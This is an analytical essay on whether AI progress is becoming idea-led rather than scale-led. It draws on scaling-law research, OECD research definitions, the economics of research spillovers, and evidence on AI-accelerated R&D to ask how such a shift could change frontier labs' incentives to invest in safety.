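# Would a Shift from Scaling to Basic Research Change AI Labs' Safety Incentives?

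## Scaling, basic research and safety spending

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Since about 2020, they have improved their models in large part by spending more on compute, the computing power used to train, test or run a model, and they could estimate beforehand roughly how much the extra spending would improve them. Some researchers expect later gains to depend more on new methods, and nobody can schedule when those will be discovered. This shift could affect how labs raise money, what they keep secret and whom they hire. Those changes could in turn affect how much labs are willing to give up to make their models safe.

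### Training compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. In training, a program feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the arithmetic this takes. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, so 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another 4. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives the rule

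$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule covers a single training run, but labs also use compute for much else. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its users. Even within research, most compute goes to work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that those runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller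 Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 23% and 12%. The rest of the money paid for experiments, machine-generated training data and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but a large compute bill does not prove that a lab is only repeating a known recipe.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, model size and data grow. Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models. They found that doubling a model's parameters cut its error by about 5%, provided data and training time were not the bottleneck. They advised labs to put most of any extra compute into larger models.

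Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

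Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between scale-led and idea-led progress. Scale-led progress comes mainly from spending more on known methods, with roughly predictable results. Idea-led progress depends on new methods, and nobody can forecast well when they will arrive or how valuable they will be. The two can overlap. Chinchilla improved on Gopher with no extra training compute because of a finding about how to use that compute, and the finding then became a standard guide to scaling.

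The law itself is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added because the model has a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the loss added because it was trained on a finite amount of text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from training runs, and a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

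The original estimates of these constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The software that did the original fit had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers on the 2022 paper later confirmed, and rounding in the printed constants made the match worse. The corrected version is

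$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

and it agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter.

For Chinchilla's own size and data, this gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, a loss of about 1.974. Because C depends on N times D, a lab with ten times the compute can multiply each by the square root of ten, about 3.16, giving about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is then 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493, or about 1.921. This is a reduction of only 2.7%, but it is about a third of the loss that more parameters and data could remove. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 13.9% to 14.6%. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.035 more. Using the original constants would overstate the reduction from the first tenfold increase by about a quarter.

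Labs often depart from the 20-token ratio on purpose. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a lab also has to pay to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small models on far more text to make them cheap to use.

Customers care about whether a model can write a working program or summarise a contract correctly, not about its loss, and the relationship between loss and ability is much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and on some tasks larger models do worse. Loss and ability are still connected. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier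 finding that models with equal loss, trained on the same data, have equal abilities, including abilities no one could have named in advance. The paper's own experiments also show how much work a forecast takes. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size revealed no usable scaling law in small models, while trying 256 produced an accurate one. Scaling is therefore "predictable" in the sense that a careful lab can forecast a larger model's loss fairly well, but its abilities less well.

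### Basic research, applied research and development

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), written for the statistical offices of mostly wealthy countries, gives the usual definitions of research, which sort work by the expected use of its results.

Basic research seeks new knowledge of how things work, "without any particular application or use in view". An AI example is studying why some neural networks first memorise their training examples and much later learn the general rule behind them. Applied research also seeks new knowledge but has a specific practical aim, such as finding a way for models to read long documents with less computation. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process, as when engineers get the long-document method working in the next model their company will sell.

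Research that a company does for business reasons can still count as basic research. The OECD has a category of "oriented" basic research, which is work in a chosen direction that should yield a broad base of knowledge for later problems. Much of the effort to understand what happens inside neural networks would fit this category. But economists often draw the line elsewhere. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) groups basic and applied work together as "research", separate from development, so a figure for corporate research may include applied work.

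Suppose a researcher proposes replacing next-token prediction with a new training objective, the quantity that training improves. It looks promising in small models, and the lab spends $100 million to try it in a large one. Under the OECD's definitions, early work on what the objective makes networks learn, with no product in mind, is basic research. Adapting it to improve reasoning is applied research. The large run most resembles "scaling up" a laboratory process, which the OECD lists under development. The whole sum does not count as basic research just because the idea is fundamental and may fail. Neither cost nor risk determines the category, because all research and development involves uncertainty.

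The accounting is more complicated if the lab sells the resulting model. For costly prototypes that also do ordinary work, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, the OECD counts only the additional cost due to their experimental nature as research and development. By the same reasoning, if an experimental model cost $100 million and a conventional model of the same size would have cost $80 million, only $20 million would count. A rule about power stations may not suit neural networks, but the example shows that testing an idea can cost far more than coming up with it. Idea-led progress is also not the same as basic research. New methods can come out of applied work or development, so a lab that depends on them might do little basic research of its own.

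### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means everything a lab gives up for safety. Public arguments about safety spending tend to focus on only research budgets or the size of safety teams. The parts of safety investment respond to different pressures, and the right-hand column of the table applies the OECD's rules for software and testing to each part.

| Part | What the lab does | Does it count as research and development? |
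|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Looks for ways to make models behave as intended, or to detect when they do not | Yes |
| Pre-release testing | Checks a finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour | New test methods do; routine tests do not |
| Safeguards | Builds and runs filters, monitoring and limits on use | Building new kinds may; running them does not |
| Security | Protects the trained parameters and internal methods from theft | New techniques do; standard encryption does not |
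| Delay | Holds back a model, or slows its development, while other safety work catches up | No |

A lab could thus double its research budget for safety while cutting the weeks it allows for testing, and its accounts would show an increase in safety spending. Delay is the hardest part to see because nobody bills the lab for it, and it can also be the most expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If holding back a model cost the company 1% of that quarter's revenue, the loss would be $168 million, more than MiniMax spent on all its research compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined. Deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up is called pacing.

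### Incentives and stated values

A lab's safety incentive is what the lab itself stands to gain or lose by investing more in safety. It doesn't include other reasons its leaders may have for caring about safety. Suppose a test costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected damage, of which the lab would bear $5 million through lawsuits and lost business. The other $45 million is a hazard externality, danger that the lab creates and others bear. The lab's incentive is to skip the test, though leaders with strong convictions might run it anyway. If customers then began to avoid untested models, at a cost to the lab of another $8 million, the lab would have an incentive to run the test even if its leaders' convictions stayed the same.

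Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public contains evidence of both kinds. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is a statement of belief, though slightly hard to interpret, because companies also list risks in such filings to protect themselves from later lawsuits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty and the founders' voting control give the leaders some room to act against the company's financial interest, but we can't infer from them how often the leaders will do so.

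Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic will not limit the pace of its development unilaterally and expects to lose to rivals unless AI starts to improve AI. If this interpretation is right, the company's leaders can sincerely believe that the danger is grave and still have a strong incentive to keep developing AI.

### The argument in four premises

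The claim that a shift towards basic research would change labs' safety incentives can be broken into four premises.

1. **Progress becomes idea-led.** Spending more on known methods stops yielding gains that labs can forecast, and further progress waits on new ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that AI is returning to an age of research after an age of scaling. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considered a narrower change: labs might get less from pretraining, the initial training on huge bodies of text, and turn to models that reason at length before they answer. The premise asks for more than that. If labs can buy steady gains by spending compute on reasoning instead, progress is still scale-led.

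2. **Ideas are harder to forecast and to own than compute.** A lab can order chips for next year and estimate the loss they will buy; it cannot order a discovery. Chips that one lab is using are also unavailable to its rivals, whereas a rival that learns of an idea can use it too. Economists call a firm's ability to keep the value of its discoveries appropriability.

3. **This changes funding, secrecy and hiring.** Investors may want different terms when they cannot tell what their money will produce. Arora and colleagues point out that corporate research projects take a long time and offer few milestones that a non-expert can judge. Labs may hide ideas that they cannot otherwise protect, and compete harder for the people who have them.

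4. **Those changes alter what a lab gains from safety investment.** The premise leaves the direction open. Patient investors could make a delayed release less costly, for instance, while greater secrecy could leave a lab unsure how close its rivals are and so less willing to wait.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the whole argument is less certain than any single premise seems. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. The last two premises can also matter without the first. A lab may become more secretive or change its investors for reasons unrelated to where progress comes from, and its safety incentives could still change.

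## How far AI progress depends on new ideas

The best-known claim that AI progress increasingly depends on new ideas is Ilya Sutskever's. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said companies had liked scaling because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". More data and compute would reliably give a better model, while research might find nothing new. But the supply of pretraining text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that 100 times the scale would transform what models can do. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people do.

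Labs had by then also begun to scale reinforcement learning, in which a program grades a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Sutskever was reluctant to call this scaling. He said that if a lab finds a more productive way to use its compute, it becomes unclear whether the lab is scaling or just using its resources.

Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised $3 billion to look for new methods, so he has a commercial interest in being right. He soon softened the claim. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote on 28 November that current methods would keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. Capability gains should have slowed in 2026 if scaling had run its course, but the softer claim allows them to continue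 while models remain poor at learning the way people do.

### Capability gains in 2026

Gains did not slow. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126.2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without a reasoning stage in September 2024, at 132.7, a rise of 6.5 points in 18 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise of 16 points from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, less than 19 months before the paper, to Claude Opus 4.8. The two comparisons cover different sets of models, so they show only roughly how the pace has changed.

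METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers similar evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the company made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

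This rules out a general stall but is compatible with Sutskever's softer claim, for which there is a little evidence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test of whether models get better at a hard task, in this case a complex board game, by attempting it. The results suggest that they struggle to. One board game is weak evidence about learning in general, and Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. We also can't tell from a lab's fast progress whether it came from larger training runs, better methods or both.

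### How much training compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these sources. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then fitted a regression:

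$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which suits a quantity that can't go above 100%. The term δ depends on when the model came out and captures methods the whole field shares. The term ν depends on who made the model and captures the developer's private techniques, its "secret sauce". The term ε captures whatever is particular to the single model.

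The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from a score of 50% to about 69%. The other terms convert into compute as well. Between the first and last of the three release periods, δ rose by 0.69, and an increase of that size is worth as much as multiplying compute by

$$10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$$

Shared methods made models about 7.5 times as compute-efficient in roughly two years. Differences between developers were larger. A typical small developer would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match the results of Microsoft, which trained mostly small models. Even within one developer, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth.

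At the frontier, however, compute far outweighed all of this. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and the regression divides the rise as follows.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute, up about 5,000-fold | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
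| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Factors particular to each model | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the rise. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. Taken separately, compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, the source of the paper's headline figure of 80–90%. That figure applies only to the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half is specific to individual models.

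Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Some of this saving may come from larger models. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among developers' private techniques, and a student model's compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher.

The study has some important limits. It uses one main test, although a second test, of mathematics, gives a similar picture. It covers nothing after March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models, because nobody had data on the compute those models use while reasoning. Including them makes frontier progress look less dependent on training compute, though compute remains the largest factor. The compute figures for large closed models are estimates by outsiders, but removing those models does not change the main result.

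The estimates of secret sauce are also least certain for the labs that matter most here. The central estimate for OpenAI is roughly a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate. Anthropic and xAI have similar ranges. The study therefore gives good evidence that developers differ, but almost none about whether the leading closed labs had much better private methods than anyone else.

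A deeper problem is that this regression would attribute most of a new method's benefit to compute if the method helped large models a great deal but small models only a little.

### Methods whose benefit grows with compute

The most important methods seem to have been of this kind. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the methods responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

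Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and removed improvements one at a time. After each removal, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older type of network called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. When the researchers added published estimates for things they had not tested, such as better training data, the total came to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

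They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Suppose that an LSTM's avoidable loss (the part that more training could remove) falls in proportion to C⁻ᵖ, and a Transformer's falls in proportion to C⁻ᑫ, with q larger than p. If the Transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute C while using only C divided by f, then

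$$f \propto C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

If p and q were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. If p were three quarters of q, the advantage would grow as the fourth root of compute, so 10,000 times as much compute would make the advantage ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their measured curves to the compute levels of 2023 and estimate that the switch to the Transformer was worth a factor of 352. The rebalancing of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in the Chinchilla paper was worth a factor of 3.7, and the rest about 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,360. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to compare them in logarithms, and on that scale the first two account for 88% of the total.

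Because of this, a yearly rate of "algorithmic progress" is a poor measure of how many new ideas there have been. A lab that had discovered nothing since 2017 and had only trained Transformers with more compute each year would have appeared to make steady algorithmic progress when compared with the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, the measured efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year against LSTMs and by 0% a year against ordinary Transformers.

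The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from these experiments, in which the largest Transformers had 29 million parameters. The older LSTM design may also look worse than it is, because few researchers have tried to optimize a large one. The two methods still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. Their analysis ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

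If the finding is right, it complicates Sutskever's view of how much compute research needs. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people came to trust the Transformer because it kept working as compute increased, and Sutskever agreed. Evaluating an idea can therefore take more compute than coming up with it. A small test of a method like the Transformer would have greatly understated its value, and some good methods might even seem to hurt performance at small scale.

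Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but they suggest a different reason for it. Economists usually model an AI system's capability as algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If A and T both start at 10, capability is 100. In the usual model, doubling A alone would raise capability to 200. In the alternative, capability would stay at 100 until the lab also had more compute, and doubling both A and T would raise it to 400. If the alternative is right, new ideas could not make up for a shortage of compute.

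Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling. A lab with rapidly growing compute has good reason to look for such methods and can test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look instead for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Mertens and colleagues provide some support for it. They found large efficiency gains in small models, which suggests that developers who want cheaper models can find ways to make them. Nobody has yet shown that the same effort would improve frontier models.

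### Three relationships between ideas and compute

New ideas could therefore matter in three quite different ways, and a lab's position would be different in each.

| Case | How progress happens | What would happen if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas replace compute | New methods reach the same or greater ability with much less compute | Progress could continue |
| Ideas need compute | New methods pay off only in larger training runs | Progress would slow, even with good ideas |
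| Compute produces ideas | AI systems do the research, and running them takes compute | Progress would depend on how much compute labs moved into research |

All three can be true at the same time, for different methods. The history that Gundlach and colleagues describe mostly fits the case where ideas need compute, while the small models in Mertens and colleagues' data look more like examples of ideas replacing compute. Sutskever's argument is also closer to replacement, although he accepts that more compute helps a lab build the best possible system.

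The premise of idea-led progress fits best where ideas replace compute. Where ideas need compute, labs would still have to wait for discoveries, but a discovery would be worth little to a company that couldn't afford to use it. Where compute produces ideas, whether the premise holds depends on how predictable automated research turns out to be. If a lab knew that another billion dollars spent on research agents would buy roughly the same improvement as the last billion, progress would be scale-led in the sense that matters to investors, even though every gain came from a new idea.

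### Whether AI systems can produce the ideas

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence that this has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company in the autumn of 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that capabilities had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

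If these figures are taken at face value, AI assistance added about 70% to Anthropic's earlier pace. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measurements also come mainly from well-specified tasks.

According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the study, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"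 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, and finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

None of this shows what kind of ideas AI systems can produce. Part of research is judging what to try next, which researchers call "taste". According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its own models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. If such judgement carries over to whole projects, any advantage a lab gets from its researchers' taste will shrink.

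Complete research projects have proved harder for AI agents. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton project that tests claims about AI self-improvement. Its graders rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the labs' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem but failed most of the complex debugging problems.

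Anthropic's description of Claude in June 2026 fits this pattern. According to The Decoder, the company said Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues shows how quickly incremental work can run out. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and The Decoder notes that the test measures what AI does alone, which is very little evidence of how much it helps researchers. Researchers at Anthropic can supply new directions when the agents run out of them, which may be why METR's study of the company found no strong diminishing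 returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Faster research also does not mean that progress would keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the Epoch index by about 0.065 points. By their estimate, the process would sustain itself without more people or compute only if that gain raised research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for each full point.

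Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity while the index rose 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. A rate of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain. But the 9% figure is an average over a long period, and the effect has probably been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

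Even a genuine acceleration could be temporary if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total to 55%, and even if it needed no compute at all, the total would fall only to 50%. After that, progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If this is right, labs could get rapid and fairly predictable gains from automated research for a while, but still have to wait for people to find a new architecture as important as the Transformer.

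## Why firms capture only part of the value of research

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies then built their products on it. Google has earned a great deal from the Transformer, but so have competitors that paid nothing for the discovery. If AI progress comes to depend on more discoveries like this, how much a lab spends looking for them will depend partly on how much of their value it expects to keep. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1950s. Very little of their evidence comes from AI, but their main arguments are general enough to apply to it.

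### Why firms underinvest in basic research

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information. He argued that private firms spend less on invention than is best for society because of uncertainty, the difficulty of capturing the value of what they invent, and what he called indivisibility.

Uncertainty matters because firms and their investors dislike large risks they can't pass on. A factory owner can insure against fire, but insurance against failed research would weaken the researchers' motive to succeed, and an insurer could not easily tell bad luck from poor work. Arrow thought the best private solution was for large corporations to run many projects at once, each small compared with the company's revenue, so that the successes would pay for the failures.

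Firms capture only part of the value of their research because they can hardly use a discovery without revealing some of it, and because employees take what they know to their next job. Patents only partly solve this. If a firm's tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, another inventor may use that information to choose chemically related metals to test. Arrow thought a patent system that charged for every such use would be impossibly complex. Economists use the term "spillovers" for the value of one firm's research that reaches others who did not pay for it.

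Arrow used "indivisibility" to mean that a discovery costs the same to make however much it is used. Each further use costs almost nothing, so society would gain most if everyone could use the discovery for free. But then the discoverer would earn nothing, and if the discoverer charges for it, some people who would have benefited go without. Stronger legal protection therefore encourages research but reduces the use of its results.

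These problems are worse for basic research, because people use its results mainly for further research. Firms find it harder to charge for that use than for use in a product, and buyers are more likely to underestimate its value. Arrow concluded that firms would underinvest most in the most basic research.

Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. He emphasised that basic research can lead to inventions in many fields, and that nobody can predict which ones. One of his examples was nylon, which began when DuPont chemists who were studying large molecules with no product in mind noticed that they could draw filaments from one of the molten materials. DuPont had businesses in several of the industries that came to use nylon, including textiles and cars, so it could keep more of the value than a less diversified company could have.

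In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of this, but he thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too much like a bet with known odds. Often the people involved had not imagined what eventually happened. For instance, William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, which led Shockley to a new theory and a Nobel Prize. Nelson had also been wrong to assume that nobody could patent scientific findings. He still thought patents on basic findings were a bad idea, because they let one owner decide who may build on them.

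### The disclosure problem

A firm that can't make full use of a discovery might try to sell it. But Arrow pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what an idea is worth until the seller explains it, and by then the buyer has the idea and no longer needs to pay.

Suppose a start-up offers a frontier lab a new training method for $500 million. If the start-up explains the method, the lab can use it without paying. If the start-up refuses, the lab can only judge the offer by what similar ones have been worth. If one such method in twenty is worth $500 million and the rest are worthless, the average value is $25 million. A start-up with a good method would not sell at that price, but one with a worthless method would.

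An enforceable patent would solve the problem, because the start-up could then explain the method safely. The start-up could also let the lab test a trained model without revealing how it made the model. Such a test is less convincing for methods that show their full value only at large scale.

### A numerical example

Suppose a lab has $1 billion to invest. All the figures here are invented. If it spends the money on a larger version of its current model, it will get back $1.5 billion. If it spends the money on research, it has a 10% chance of finding an idea worth $20 billion to the AI industry as a whole, and otherwise gets nothing. The lab's expected receipts from research are

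$$p \times V \times s$$

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the idea to the industry and s is the share of that value the lab keeps.

The research has an expected value of $2 billion to the industry as a whole, which makes it the industry's better investment. The lab must keep at least 50% of that value to break even on average, and 75% to do as well as it would by scaling up. A lab that expected to keep 60% would therefore scale up.

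| Chance of success | Expected value to the industry | Share needed to break even | Share needed to match scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | 100% | Impossible (150%) |
| 7.5% | $1.5 billion | 67% | 100% |
| 10% | $2 billion | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | $4 billion | 25% | 37.5% |
| 30% | $6 billion | 17% | 25% |

In this simple model, a lab that captured all the value of its research would need a 7.5% chance of success to prefer research, while a lab that captured only a quarter would need 30%. Better protection for ideas can therefore make up for worse odds of finding them, and vice versa.

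These are averages, and even a lab that kept 75% would lose its whole investment nine times out of ten. It could spread the risk over ten independent projects of the same kind, but they would cost $10 billion, and there would still be a 35% chance that all ten failed. Arrow's solution works much better when each project is small.

Nelson's objection applies here too, because a real lab would not know that its chance of success was 10%. One sensible person might estimate 5% and another 20%. The first would reject the project even if the lab could keep all the value, while the second would approve it if the lab could keep 40% of it.

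### Why some firms do basic research anyway

American businesses funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, 43% of the country's total (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020, *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*). Economists have offered several explanations for why firms spend so much on work whose value they can't fully keep.

A firm has to do its own research to understand other people's. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) called a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use its "absorptive capacity". They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A lab whose staff had never worked on new architectures might not notice which of a thousand published papers mattered.

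In the example above, suppose that having a research team also lets the lab use $500 million worth of ideas from elsewhere that it would otherwise have missed. The share it needs to break even falls from 50% to 25%, and the share it needs to match scaling up falls from 75% to 50%. This benefit grows with the amount of useful knowledge that leaks out of other labs. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) showed that spillovers within an industry may therefore increase its research spending, contrary to the traditional result. But a lab could get much of the benefit from a team that was good at following other people's work, without expensive attempts at its own discoveries.

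Some evidence suggests that ideas are harder to absorb than Arrow's theory implies. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that advances in abstract university knowledge had little or no effect on what companies did, but that people trained at universities made companies more innovative. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* adds the example of the chef Thomas Keller, whose restaurant, the French Laundry, stayed in business after he published its recipes. The difficulty of absorbing ideas probably protects frontier labs from each other less than it protects most firms, because the companies that had the most trouble using outside ideas were those behind the technological frontier, and a frontier lab's rivals employ people who can understand its work.

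The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought in 1990 that some corporate basic research was accidental. According to AcaWiki's summary of his paper, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, firms trying to solve practical problems sometimes made basic discoveries, a few of which won Nobel Prizes. He also thought that basic research suited established firms that could plan far ahead, and that taking part in a research community was often the best way to keep up with its work.

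Keeping up can help a firm be first, which is valuable even if everybody copies the idea later. Suppose the $20 billion idea yields its value evenly over five years, and the lab has it alone for the first year and then shares the value equally with three rivals. The lab gets the first $4 billion and a quarter of the remaining $16 billion, or 40% of the total. With a second year alone, it would get 55%, enough to cover the cost of the research at a 10% chance of success.

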